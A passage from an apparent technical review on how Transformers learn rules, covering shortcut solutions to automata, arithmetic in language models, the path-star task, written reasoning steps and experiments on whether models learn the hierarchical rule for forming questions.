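where σ<sub>t</sub> is the symbol and δ is a fixed rule for changing state. For parity there are two states, even and odd. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. A recurrent network can follow this rule directly, taking one step per symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, asked how a Transformer could reach the same states with far fewer layers than the input has symbols. They call any such solution a shortcut. The word here means a computation with fewer steps than the input has symbols. It can be exact on every input, and it needn't involve a misleading cue.

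One method that works for every automaton treats each symbol as an instruction, here "flip" or "keep", and merges neighbouring instructions in pairs. Two flips cancel out, so they merge into "keep".

| Stage | Result for the string 10110010 |
|---|---|
| Each symbol as an instruction | flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, keep, flip, keep |
| After one round of merging | flip, keep, keep, flip |
| After two rounds | flip, flip |
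| After three rounds | keep |

The result is "keep", so the number of ones is even. Eight symbols take three rounds, and a thousand take about ten. Liu and colleagues proved that a Transformer can simulate any automaton this way, with a number of layers proportional to log T for an input of T symbols.

Parity has an even shorter solution, with only one layer. Spreading attention equally over the eight symbols gives an average of 4/8. Since the model has information about position, it can convert this average into a count of 4. The feedforward part of the layer, a small network that processes each position separately, then has to map 4 to "even". Liu and colleagues proved that a large class of automata, which they call solvable, has solutions whose number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input. For the rest, such as one that tracks every possible reordering of five objects, no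 fixed number of layers is enough for all lengths, unless two classes of problems called TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are the same. Theorists generally conjecture that they differ.

Training can find such solutions. Liu and colleagues trained Transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. Other runs often did much worse, and some lost accuracy as training continued. The training data included the correct state after every symbol, which probably made the task easier than learning from the final answer alone.

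The solutions were less accurate on sequences unlike those in training. In the parity training data, half the symbols were ones on average. Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues changed this proportion, and it fell sharply on longer strings. The model's reliance on counting ones explains the first result fairly well. A random string of 100 bits rarely has more than 65 ones, so the feedforward part is almost never trained to map 80 to "even". An LSTM, which only has to track two states, stayed accurate throughout. The one-layer solution is exact in principle, but a model that has learned it only for common counts has also learned a shortcut in the ordinary sense.

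### Multiplication, then and now

Long multiplication also takes many steps, and it was a well-known weakness of language models in 2023. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step of the calculation.

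Some digits of a product are easy to get without doing the whole calculation. Dziri and colleagues measured how much a few input digits X reveal about an output digit Y by

[H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 for the last digit of a product given the last digits of the two factors, because they determine it completely. The first digits of the factors also reveal a lot about the first digit of the product. The models learned these patterns, so even their wrong answers were often partly right.

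Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models mostly matched fragments of calculations they had seen before. The fragments needed for correctly solved problems appeared more often in the training data than those needed for problems the models got wrong. This fits their conclusion, but common fragments may also be easier to compute. Their stronger evidence is that, for products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written steps with at least one error. The steps therefore can't fully explain how the model got those answers.

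The low scores no longer hold, at least for models that can reason before answering. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested multiplication of numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models that answered without reasoning did very poorly, and on average none got more than 60% of the digits right before its first mistake. Scores improved only when models could reason at length, and the leading models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a single hard calculation. Kreitner and colleagues couldn't rule out that the companies' systems had used a hidden calculator. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check from June 2026, found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got 35 out of 35 multiplications right, including products of two nine-digit numbers.

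Without written steps, mistakes can appear on much smaller problems. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) told GPT-5.2 to give only the answer, then looked for the smallest problem it got wrong. The model correctly computed every product of numbers up to 126 but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. It also answered that 11000 contains an odd number of ones. The method searches for a single failure, so these results don't show that GPT-5.2 was bad at either task overall.

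### What happens inside a model that does arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". They replaced one component's activation at a time with its value from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention components carried information about the numbers and the operator to the last position. The feedforward parts of the middle and later layers then produced the answer at that position, and about 200 neurons in each of these layers were enough for most of the effect.

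Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it makes all those answers more probable. Others respond when the first number is even or when a number falls in a certain range. The model answers 158 when the neurons together give that answer the most support, so no single neuron has to compute it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

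Of the most important neurons, 91% could be classified by the pattern they respond to. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems with that pattern by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems, so the neurons do contribute to the answers. In Pythia-6.9B, the same kind of mechanism already accounted for most correct answers in the earliest saved copy that was good at arithmetic, and it developed gradually after that.

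A set of heuristics can still give an exact answer. If one neuron indicates that the answer is between 150 and 159 and another indicates that it ends in 8, the answer must be 158. In practice, the models got some problems wrong. These problems had more relevant neurons on average than the ones the models got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

This may not be how all language models do arithmetic. The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has no separate digits to add in columns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read digits separately may work differently. The method may also depend on model size. Sato measured the correlation between Qwen2.5 models' accuracy on a multiplication problem and how often related text appears in a large web collection. It fell from 0.27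 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. The larger models' mistakes also looked more like slips in a real calculation. For example, one gave 1,006 for 34 × 29. The correct answer is 986, so the last digit was right and the error could have come from carrying.

Standard training may fail to find a multiplication method that the layers could carry out. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that models with 2 to 12 layers got less than 1% of products of two four-digit numbers right. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a model trained with implicit chain-of-thought, where the training examples include the intermediate steps at first, then gradually omit them. The model learned to connect each digit of the product with the distant input digits that affect it. Ordinary next-word training didn't encourage models to learn those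 connections.

### When an easy rule uses up the training signal

The path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024, shows another way training can miss a solution. A model receives a shuffled list of links that form a star, with several arms running out from one starting point. Given the starting point and the end of one arm, it has to write out that arm in order. In an example from *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), twelve arms start at 29, the chosen arm ends at 2, and the answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2.

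The only difficult choice is 12, because the model has to trace the arm back from 2 through 59 and 6 to find it. In standard training, however, the model is given the correct earlier items when it predicts each new one. Given 12, it can find 6 by looking up the link that starts at 12. The same lookup gives 59 and then 2, and the model can copy 29 from the question. Only the prediction of 12 therefore provides a training signal for tracing a whole arm. The trained models choose the first step at chance, which is one in twelve here.

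Unlike the overlap heuristic in natural language inference, the lookup never gives a wrong answer when the earlier items are correct. It is harmful because it leaves only one item in each training example from which the model can learn the search.

Bachmann and Nagarajan took this as evidence of a basic flaw in next-word prediction. Frydenlund confirmed that an eight-layer model fails even on a star with nine points, but found that small changes to training make the task learnable. One change is to hide or replace some of the earlier items. If 12 is missing, the model can no longer look up what follows it, but can find 6 by tracing back from 2 through 59. Finding 12 requires most of the same steps, so this trains the model on part of that search. Training the model to rank all the upcoming items also worked.

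These results show that next-word training can teach this kind of search. But the changes helped less as the stars got larger, so none of them is a general solution.

### Learning a rule from indirect evidence

Transformers can sometimes learn a rule from an indirect training signal. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer Transformers to predict rows of zeros and ones, where each cell's next value was the parity of its current value and those of its two neighbours. Of the eight possible three-cell patterns, Gray hid the correct output for one, such as 101, throughout training. The correct output for 101 is 0, but the three most similar patterns (001, 111 and 100) all give 1. Gray proved that several standard similarity-based methods must get the hidden pattern wrong.

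The models predicted four rows in succession, using their predictions for one row as input for the next. A wrong value for 101 therefore caused errors in later cells where the training data did give the right answer. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs got the hidden pattern right at least 70% of the time. After 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs did, but the longer training covered only the six patterns that had failed completely at first. The runs had different starting values and hid different patterns.

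Gray's other test is closer to the work on new combinations in COGS. The model receives five numbers, a, b, c, d and u, where

(a ∘<sub>1</sub> b) ∘<sub>2</sub> c = d.

The model has to work out which of seven operations each of the symbols ∘<sub>1</sub> and ∘<sub>2</sub> stands for, then calculate e = a ∘<sub>1</sub> b and f = e ∘<sub>2</sub> u. Gray left out each of the 49 pairs of operations in turn and trained new models on the other 48. Accuracy on the missing pair averaged 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%. The best method based on interpolation, which predicts new cases from similar training examples, averaged 4.3%.

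The models did more than interpolate, but they were far from reliable. Their accuracy on the pairs they had trained on was 88% to 94%. A program that estimated each operation from the same training data and then tried every pair scored at least 99% on the seven missing pairs for which Gray reports a result. The data therefore contained enough information, but the Transformers used only part of it. The title also fits the first experiment better than this one, because here the models had seen both operations with other partners and only the combination was new.

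### Building trees in layers

To handle sentence structure, a model also has to combine words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* that a Transformer can do this one level at a time. Their construction for a grammar of depth d has d Transformer layers followed by 5d + 7 feedforward layers. At each level, attention gathers the parts of a phrase, and the feedforward network looks up which kind of phrase they form. The final layers compute which words could come next.

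The length of the longest sentence can grow exponentially with the depth of the grammar, so the number of layers can be much smaller than the number of words. An automaton for the same grammar might need exponentially many states, so the automata theorems give a weaker result.

The proof only covers grammars without recursion, in which no type of phrase can contain another phrase of the same type. Its attention weights depend only on position and leave out softmax, which normally makes them add up to 1. The network also needs more neurons for every additional tree shape, so the construction is impractical for ordinary English. Most importantly, the proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Still, it makes a shortage of layers seem a less likely reason for the failures on COGS sentences nested only three deep.

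Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied what training does find. Parley generated sentences from an artificial grammar with three levels, in which every phrase has two or three parts, and trained Transformers to predict the last symbol. The best possible predictor uses the inside–outside algorithm. Its inside pass considers every stretch of the sentence and computes

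M<sub>i,λ</sub>[z] = P(x<sub>i</sub>, …, x<sub>i+λ−1</sub> | z),

the probability that a phrase of type z would produce the λ symbols starting at position i. It starts with short stretches and combines them into longer ones. Some stretches look like phrases only by coincidence, so an outside pass then uses the rest of the sentence to correct the analysis.

The models' errors fell in stages. At first the models used only the last two or three symbols, and only the early layers contributed much. Later, they used more of the hidden tree. Parley could calculate the error at each stage from the grammar. Probes showed that the middle layers came to hold the most abstract information about the tree, while later layers refined the prediction. Together with the falling errors, this is good evidence that next-word training can teach a model to use more than local cues.

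Parley tested the models on sentences in which every phrase has three parts. Such sentences had a probability of about 1 in 8,000 in the mixed training data, and the models trained on batches of 128 newly generated sentences, so one would appear about every 64 batches. Although Parley describes this structure as practically unseen, the test measures generalisation to a rare structure, which is easier than generalising to one that never appears in training.

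### Writing out the steps

Writing out intermediate steps lets a Transformer do more computation than its layers allow in one pass, because each symbol it writes becomes input for the next pass. In the parity experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Transformers to write down each state and gave them a bias towards recent symbols. These models stayed accurate on longer strings and on unusual numbers of ones. On four of Gray's missing pairs, average accuracy fell from 52.8% to 20.8% when models had to name the operations without writing the calculation.

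Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) proved how much such steps can help for one family of artificial languages in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits of Reasoning*. Each text is the bottom row of a tree in which every symbol influences those directly below it. In one version, each symbol usually copies the one above it, and in the other, each is a random colour different from the one above. With d branches at every point and h levels, the text has n = d<sup>h</sup> symbols, so three branches and eight levels give 6,561 symbols.

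If a model writes the text in blocks and can see only the previous block, distant parts of its text are too weakly related in the copying version. In the colour version, its text will almost certainly not fit any valid tree if there are enough branches for the number of colours. To avoid these failures, the model must see an amount of text proportional to n. A model that can keep notes needs only memory proportional to log n to produce texts with exactly the right probabilities, because the notes need only describe the current branch of the tree. In the example, that means eight levels instead of thousands of symbols.

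The proof of failure applies to an ideal predictor with a limited view of the text, not to a Transformer. Gaitonde and colleagues then trained Transformers on the same languages, and the results closely matched their predictions, with and without notes. These results don't show that a Transformer needs notes when it can see the whole text, that a model would invent useful notes for itself, or that ordinary language has such a convenient structure.

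Each written step also has to be small enough for the model to do. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that learned to split a multiplication into simple products. It usually got these products right and could add two numbers almost perfectly. But it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication because the format required it to add up to nine products in one step. Adding them one at a time would have been a better test of whether written steps help.

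If each step of a calculation has an independent chance ε of error and the model never recovers, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, or about 37% for 100 steps with a 1% error rate. Dziri and colleagues used a similar argument to suggest that Transformers would fail on long calculations. The perfect multiplication scores from June 2026 show that such failure isn't inevitable in practice, since a model can make fewer errors or notice and correct them. Checking is harder when the first step is to interpret a sentence. On HANS, step-by-step prompting helped with some constructions but made others worse.

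## Turning statements into questions after ambiguous training

In Parley's experiment, models made better predictions during training when they used more of the hidden tree. With the yes/no questions about walruses and newts, learning to move the main auxiliary doesn't improve predictions, because moving the first auxiliary already gets every training question right. If a model learns to move the main auxiliary anyway, it must have an inductive bias towards this hierarchical rule, or the training data must contain other evidence for it. McCoy and colleagues published the standard version of this test in 2020, and researchers have since used it to work out when Transformers learn the hierarchical rule.

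### The two tasks

A small artificial grammar with a 75-word vocabulary generates the sentences. Each training example consists of a statement, a marker and an output. The marker indicates whether the model should copy the statement or turn it into a question. In the question examples, relative clauses occur only on the object, as in "the newts do see my yak who does fly", so the first auxiliary is always the main one. Statements with a relative clause on the subject appear only in the copying examples.

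In the test, the model has to turn those statements into questions too. For example, the linear rule turns "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", and the hierarchical rule turns it into "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?"

McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, because their networks often cut sentences short or confused similar words later. They left out statements whose two auxiliaries were the same or differed in number, so a model couldn't choose the right auxiliary just by checking whether the subject was plural. The grammar has four auxiliaries (do, does, don't and doesn't), so random guessing would score 25%. A score near 0% usually means the model follows the linear rule.

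A second task, tense inflection, tests whether a preference for the hierarchical rule extends beyond questions. The model has to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("swims"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("swim"). In training, the two nouns are always both singular or both plural, so both rules give the correct verb.

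McCoy and colleagues tested several kinds of recurrent network, and two kinds usually moved the main auxiliary, with median scores of 78% and 64%. But on the second task, tense inflection, the same networks almost always made the verb agree with the nearest noun, so their success with auxiliaries did not come from a general bias towards hierarchical rules. Only a network built around each sentence's correct tree followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

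### Early Transformers and early stopping

The first results for Transformers were worse. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained three-layer Transformers from ten random seeds. The models did well on new sentences of the familiar types, but their median score on the test questions was 0.03%, with almost no variation between seeds.

The Transformers made similar mistakes on two further tasks. When negating "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", they put "not" in the first clause instead of the main one. When translating sentences like "The boy by the king sees himself" into logical notation, they treated "himself" as referring to the king. Petty and Frank concluded that Transformers succeed on grammar tests because of large amounts of training data and not because of any helpful bias in the architecture.

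Earlier studies had used early stopping, the common practice of ending training once accuracy on held-out in-distribution examples stops improving. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) instead trained models for 300,000 steps, using depths of 2 to 10 layers and ten seeds for each depth. When early stopping would have ended training, the models with the best depth averaged below 40% on the test questions and below 50% on tense inflection. By the end, the averages were a little under 90% and 80%, respectively. Accuracy on familiar sentence types had been almost perfect for most of that time, so it did not reflect this improvement.

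Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. The name comes from earlier work on grokking, in which small networks memorised a set of arithmetic problems and began to solve new ones only much later. The comparison is loose because the question-forming models could already handle new sentences of familiar types before the change, so they weren't just memorising. They seem to have moved from one general rule to another.

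Generalisation also depended on depth, with most runs succeeding at intermediate depths and few or none at the shallowest and deepest. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a network that combines words along a binary tree could approximate each Transformer's internal computation. The approximation was best at the depth that generalised best, but the trees that fitted the failed models were also close to the correct ones. This is another case of a model's internal states reflecting a structure that the model doesn't reliably use.

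### Predicting the statement as well as the question

The two studies differed in training objective as well as training length. Petty and Frank trained their models only to produce the output, whereas Murty and colleagues used ordinary next-word prediction, which also covers the input statement. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training objective explained the different results.

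Consider the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", followed by a marker and the question. Counting punctuation and the marker, this comes to 21 tokens, and the question starts at the twelfth. Next-word prediction minimises

L = −Σ<sub>i=2</sub><sup>21</sup> log p(s<sub>i</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>i−1</sub>),

where s<sub>i</sub> is token number *i*. In sequence-to-sequence training, one part of the model reads the statement and another writes the question, and the sum starts at i = 12. Prefix language modelling also starts the sum at 12 but uses a single network for both. The other two objectives were choosing the right auxiliary from a list and filling in blanks where an auxiliary might go.

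Ahuja and colleagues compared these five objectives on English questions, German questions, passive sentences, tense inflection and a simpler agreement task. They trained models with five seeds for each combination of objective and task, except two combinations where the objective didn't suit the task. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on familiar sentence types. Only next-word prediction gave high scores on the separating sentences in all five tasks, though it averaged about 76% on English questions and on tense inflection.

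Changing model size didn't bring the other objectives up to that level on English questions. Prefix language modelling with 12 layers came closest, averaging 60% with three perfect runs out of five. In some settings, prefix language modelling also matched next-word prediction on German questions and passives. Predicting the statement therefore helps but isn't strictly necessary.

One plausible reason it helps is that auxiliaries in this grammar agree with their subjects. A model can better predict "do" in "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" if it connects the word with "newts". A model trained only on outputs can copy "do" from the statement without learning what it agrees with. Ahuja and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

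### Two rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues also looked for the two rules inside a model that had trained for 15,000 steps and scored 30% on the test questions. They switched off some of its attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) and left all other parameters unchanged. They chose which heads to keep using a procedure that minimised errors on selected examples while keeping as few heads as possible.

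Ahuja and colleagues used 1% of the test questions to search the model for a subnetwork that answered them correctly, and found one that scored 100% on such questions. They then searched for a subnetwork that answered the training data correctly but the test questions wrongly, and found one that scored 0% on the test questions but was still perfect on familiar types. The same model therefore contained one subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule and another that followed the linear rule. Both remained as training continued, even when the whole model came to favour the hierarchical rule. When the researchers added 10,000 training examples that contradicted the linear rule, the linear subnetwork disappeared.

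As a control, they applied the procedure to networks with random parameters and got only 25%. This shows the procedure can't create a rule from nothing, but doesn't completely rule out that it assembled one from useful parts the trained model had never combined in that way. The method also failed on models with one attention head per layer, although those models averaged about 70% on the test questions. Competing subnetworks may therefore be only one of several ways a Transformer ends up between the two rules.

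### Which grammar explains the data better?

Why would next-word prediction favour the hierarchical rule at all? Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simplest good explanation of the sentences as a whole, even if the linear rule is simpler for questions alone. They test this idea with the method that Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier had used in 2011. For a grammar G and data D, Bayes' rule gives

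p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) p(G).

The prior, p(G), is higher for simpler grammars. In their version, it falls with each additional type of phrase and each additional rule for expanding a phrase. The likelihood, p(D | G), is higher when the grammar gives more probability to the sentences that occur and less to others.

Two grammars describe the simple agreement task. In the hierarchical one, phrases nest inside phrases and the verb agrees with its subject. The linear one builds sentences from left to right, and the verb agrees with the most recent noun. The training data contained only sentence types that both grammars allow. Two other grammars serve as comparisons. One lists every sentence type separately, and the other, called "one-state", lets any kind of word follow any other. The table gives log-probabilities, so the number closest to zero is best.

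| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar has the best balance of fit and compactness. It fits the data slightly less well than the linear grammar but is much more compact, with 38 rules instead of 63. The linear grammar needs more rules because it can't reuse a phrase in different positions. The one-state grammar is best when there are only 12 types, because there is too little variety to justify a more complicated grammar.

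Transformers trained on the same sentences behaved much as the totals would predict. After training on 120 types, they chose the right verb form nearly 100% of the time on sentences where the rules give different answers. After training on 12 types, they scored about 50%, showing no preference for either rule.

This explanation is appealing, but the evidence for it comes from one simple task and two datasets. The totals also depend on how well the researchers wrote each grammar. When Ahuja and colleagues searched automatically for more compact versions of the grammars, the hierarchical grammar's lead on the larger dataset shrank from 229 to 67. It still kept its lead, and changing the settings of the prior 49 times did not alter the result.

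A bigger problem is that simplicity alone doesn't explain the course of learning. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) object in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that if the hierarchical rule is simpler, it is unclear why models learn the linear rule first and why some runs never switch to the hierarchical one.

### Which sentences teach the hierarchical rule

Qin and colleagues tested how the copying examples affect what models learn. They made three versions of the training data, each with all the question examples. The first had no copying examples, the second had only copying examples with right-branching statements, in which any relative clause comes at the end, and the third had only copying examples with centre-embedded statements. They trained models on each version using the same 50 random seeds.

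None of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule when the training data had no centre-embedded statements. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. All the models had perfect accuracy on familiar question types.

Qin and colleagues argue that a right-branching sentence puts each subject close to its verb, so a rule based on neighbouring words is good enough. In "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", however, "do" comes straight after "fly", so to predict it a model has to keep track of "newts" while it processes another verb. A tree is an efficient way to do this, and once a model uses trees for statements, it can use them for questions too.

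The copied statements, such as the one about the walruses that the newt does confuse, are only indirect evidence of how to form a question. McCoy and colleagues had seen a related effect when they trained a recurrent network on both question formation and tense inflection. Adding unambiguous question examples raised its score on tense inflection from 4% to 99%, provided that the sentences in both tasks had auxiliaries. They suspected that the improvement came from sentences in the question data that showed agreement over a distance, and not from the questions themselves. Adding unambiguous tense examples did not improve question formation.

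The models trained without centre-embedded statements didn't clearly learn the linear rule either. They scored about 25% on the test questions, which is chance. When centre-embedded statements made up 1% of the copied statements, the score fell to 0%, which means the models applied the linear rule consistently. Apparently, a model needs some experience with this type of sentence before it can apply any rule to it. Failure to learn the hierarchical rule is therefore not always evidence of a shortcut.

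The results for tense inflection were similar, although here the centre-embedded sentences could appear in the main task. Qin and colleagues varied the share of these sentences in the training data from 5% upwards. At 5%, most models scored below chance on right-branching test sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here". By 50%, most models succeeded on both right-branching and centre-embedded sentences.

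### Variety of sentence structures

The number of different structures in the training data matters as well as the kind. Qin and colleagues counted two sentences as having the same structure if they differed only in their words, like "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples". They varied the number of structures among 50,000 centre-embedded statements.

With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models didn't learn a general rule. Models trained on a single structure applied the hierarchical rule to that structure and similar ones but guessed on very different ones. With about 5 to 20 structures, accuracy swung up and down during training. With at least 50, most models settled on the hierarchical rule.

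When 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, more variety in the remaining 1% led models to settle on the linear rule, so variety alone doesn't favour the hierarchical rule. Variety seems to make memorising individual structures less useful, while the balance between right-branching and centre-embedded sentences affects which rule models learn instead. This fits Ahuja and colleagues' results for 12 and 120 sentence types, and resembles Moisio and colleagues' finding that more kinds of noun phrase helped models with the modified subjects in COGS.

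### Runs that settle and runs that don't

Even with identical data, the outcome depends on the random seed. To measure how much a run's accuracy moves around, Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and calculated its total variation,

TV = (1/|T|) Σ<sub>t</sub> |Acc<sub>t</sub> − Acc<sub>t−1</sub>|,

where Acc<sub>t</sub> is the accuracy on separating sentences at test *t* and |T| is the number of tests. Over 150 tests, a run that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% has a TV of about 0.7 percentage points. If accuracy moves by 40 points between each test and the next, TV is 40.

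Fifty models were trained on each of five mixtures of right-branching and centre-embedded statements. In every mixture, the stable runs ended with accuracy near 0% or 100% on unfamiliar sentence types, so each of these models had settled on one rule. In runs that ended in between, accuracy was still fluctuating. Mixtures with substantial amounts of both kinds of sentence had more unstable runs. Accuracy on familiar sentence types was stable in all runs, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

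On the original training data, the models went through the same sequence that Murty and colleagues had observed, but less smoothly. Every run fell to 0% accuracy on the separating sentences, so all the models learned the linear rule first. Accuracy later rose, often with large swings, and some runs remained unstable to the end. This makes Murty and colleagues' result about depth a little less secure, because they counted a run as successful if its accuracy ever passed 80%, which could include runs that later fell back.

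In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to 80 seeds per setting and 600,000 steps. When 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, three-layer models formed a single group that scored around 70%. Six-layer models split into two groups, with most at 100% and some at 0%, because they applied a rule more consistently but did not all apply the same one. Some six-layer models still applied the linear rule when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this data may not have been varied enough.

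When models split like this, their average describes almost none of them. Small samples can also mislead. If each run has a 75% chance of learning the hierarchical rule, all five runs in an experiment will succeed about 24% of the time (0.75<sup>5</sup>), and a researcher could easily conclude that the method always works. Ahuja and colleagues' comparison of objectives used five seeds, so its broad pattern is more reliable than its exact averages.

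Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a larger pretrained model, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They made 80 copies, each with new random values in the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When a tenth of the mixture was questions, one group of copies scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format, and another scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from guessing. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version all scored around 25% or above. The experiment shows that random variation can divide larger models into groups, but it has little to do with grammar.

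### Pretraining on natural text

All of these question-forming models started from random parameters. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) instead tested models that had already learned from ordinary text. They fine-tuned T5, BART and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART, on ambiguous questions and passives in English and German. For passives, the linear rule moves the second noun to the front, which is wrong when the subject contains a prepositional phrase. The table shows how often each model moved the right word in sentences where the rules give different answers.

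| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer Transformer, no pretraining | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |
| mT5 with random parameters, best score | 50% | 44% | 25% | 50% |

The last row controls for model size. Mueller and colleagues gave mT5 random parameters and trained it for up to 500 passes through the data, compared with 10 for the pretrained models. It never came close to the pretrained version, so size alone isn't enough. The pretrained models' scores are averages over fine-tuning. On English questions, mBART's accuracy peaked above 90%, so it too was unstable.

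These models learned the hierarchical rule with sequence-to-sequence training. The same kind of training had failed on English questions when Ahuja and colleagues started from random parameters, so pretraining can make up for an unhelpful fine-tuning objective. Mueller and colleagues' experiment with two languages also suggests that mT5 learned a series of operations on phrases. After learning to form passives from English examples alone, it moved the correct noun in German sentences too, but used English word order and left the German case endings unchanged.

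The models might have learned the correct rule directly from examples in their pretraining data. To check, Mueller and colleagues searched 118.3 million English sentences from mT5's training data for statements next to the matching question. They found 13 such pairs with two auxiliaries, all of which fitted the linear rule. They estimated that all of the English data would contain only about two pairs that contradict that rule.

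This search was too narrow to settle the matter. A question like "Has the company that hasn't paid closed?" is evidence for the hierarchical rule even if the matching statement doesn't appear nearby. Yang and colleagues didn't require a nearby statement when they estimated that 0.22% of child-directed speech separates the two rules. Billions of sentences of web text almost certainly contain many such questions. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data probably included the structures in the test. Their results show that a model can learn to favour the hierarchical rule from ordinary text, but not that it did so from indirect evidence alone.

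A follow-up, *How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023), compared versions of T5 pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. Adding layers improved the models' questions much more than widening them did. A narrow, deep model did about as well on questions as a wide, shallow one with more parameters, and better on passives. Pretraining on 5 million words of child-directed speech also had more effect than pretraining on far larger amounts of Wikipedia text.

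### Do these explanations conflict?

Sequence-to-sequence training still failed on English questions when Ahuja and colleagues trained every objective for 300,000 steps on the question task and tried a range of depths. This conflicts with Murty and colleagues' conclusion that the early failures came from stopping training too soon and using models of the wrong depth. Sequence-to-sequence training did do well on tense inflection, where Petty and Frank's models had failed. Longer training or larger models may explain the improvement on that task, while the objective explains more of the difference on questions.

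The training data can't be the whole explanation either. Petty and Frank's Transformers still learned the linear rule, even though their question task was based on McCoy and colleagues' data, which includes centre-embedded statements to copy. In this artificial grammar, centre-embedded sentences seem to be necessary but not sufficient for learning the hierarchical rule. They may help more when the objective makes the model predict them from scratch, which would link the findings about data and objective.

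The late change that Murty and colleagues observed may also depend on the training data. Qin and colleagues argue that it happens because right-branching and centre-embedded sentences lead a model towards different rules. If nearly all the copied statements are of one kind, the model can settle on a rule without a long delay.

Training time might also explain why two studies appear to disagree about how much of the data must be centre-embedded for a model to learn the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues found that adding just 1% of right-branching statements to otherwise centre-embedded ones sharply reduced the chance of learning the rule. Zhao and colleagues trained for twice as long, and their average score was already about 80% when only 10% of the copied statements were centre-embedded.

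Most of the findings are therefore consistent if the effects of objective, data and training time depend on one another. How these factors interact is less certain, because none of these experiments varied all three together, and the studies used different model sizes and numbers of seeds. With models this small, it would be feasible to run an experiment that crossed all three factors, with at least 50 seeds for each combination.

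### From 72 words to real language

Qin and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 72 items, and an earlier version of *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* reports that its models had between 12 and 25 million parameters. The sentences have no connected meaning, and every verb in the question task has an auxiliary, so "my walrus moves" becomes "my walrus does move". This simplicity lets researchers know exactly what evidence the training data contains, remove one kind of sentence and repeat the training dozens of times. None of this is practical with a model trained on trillions of words.

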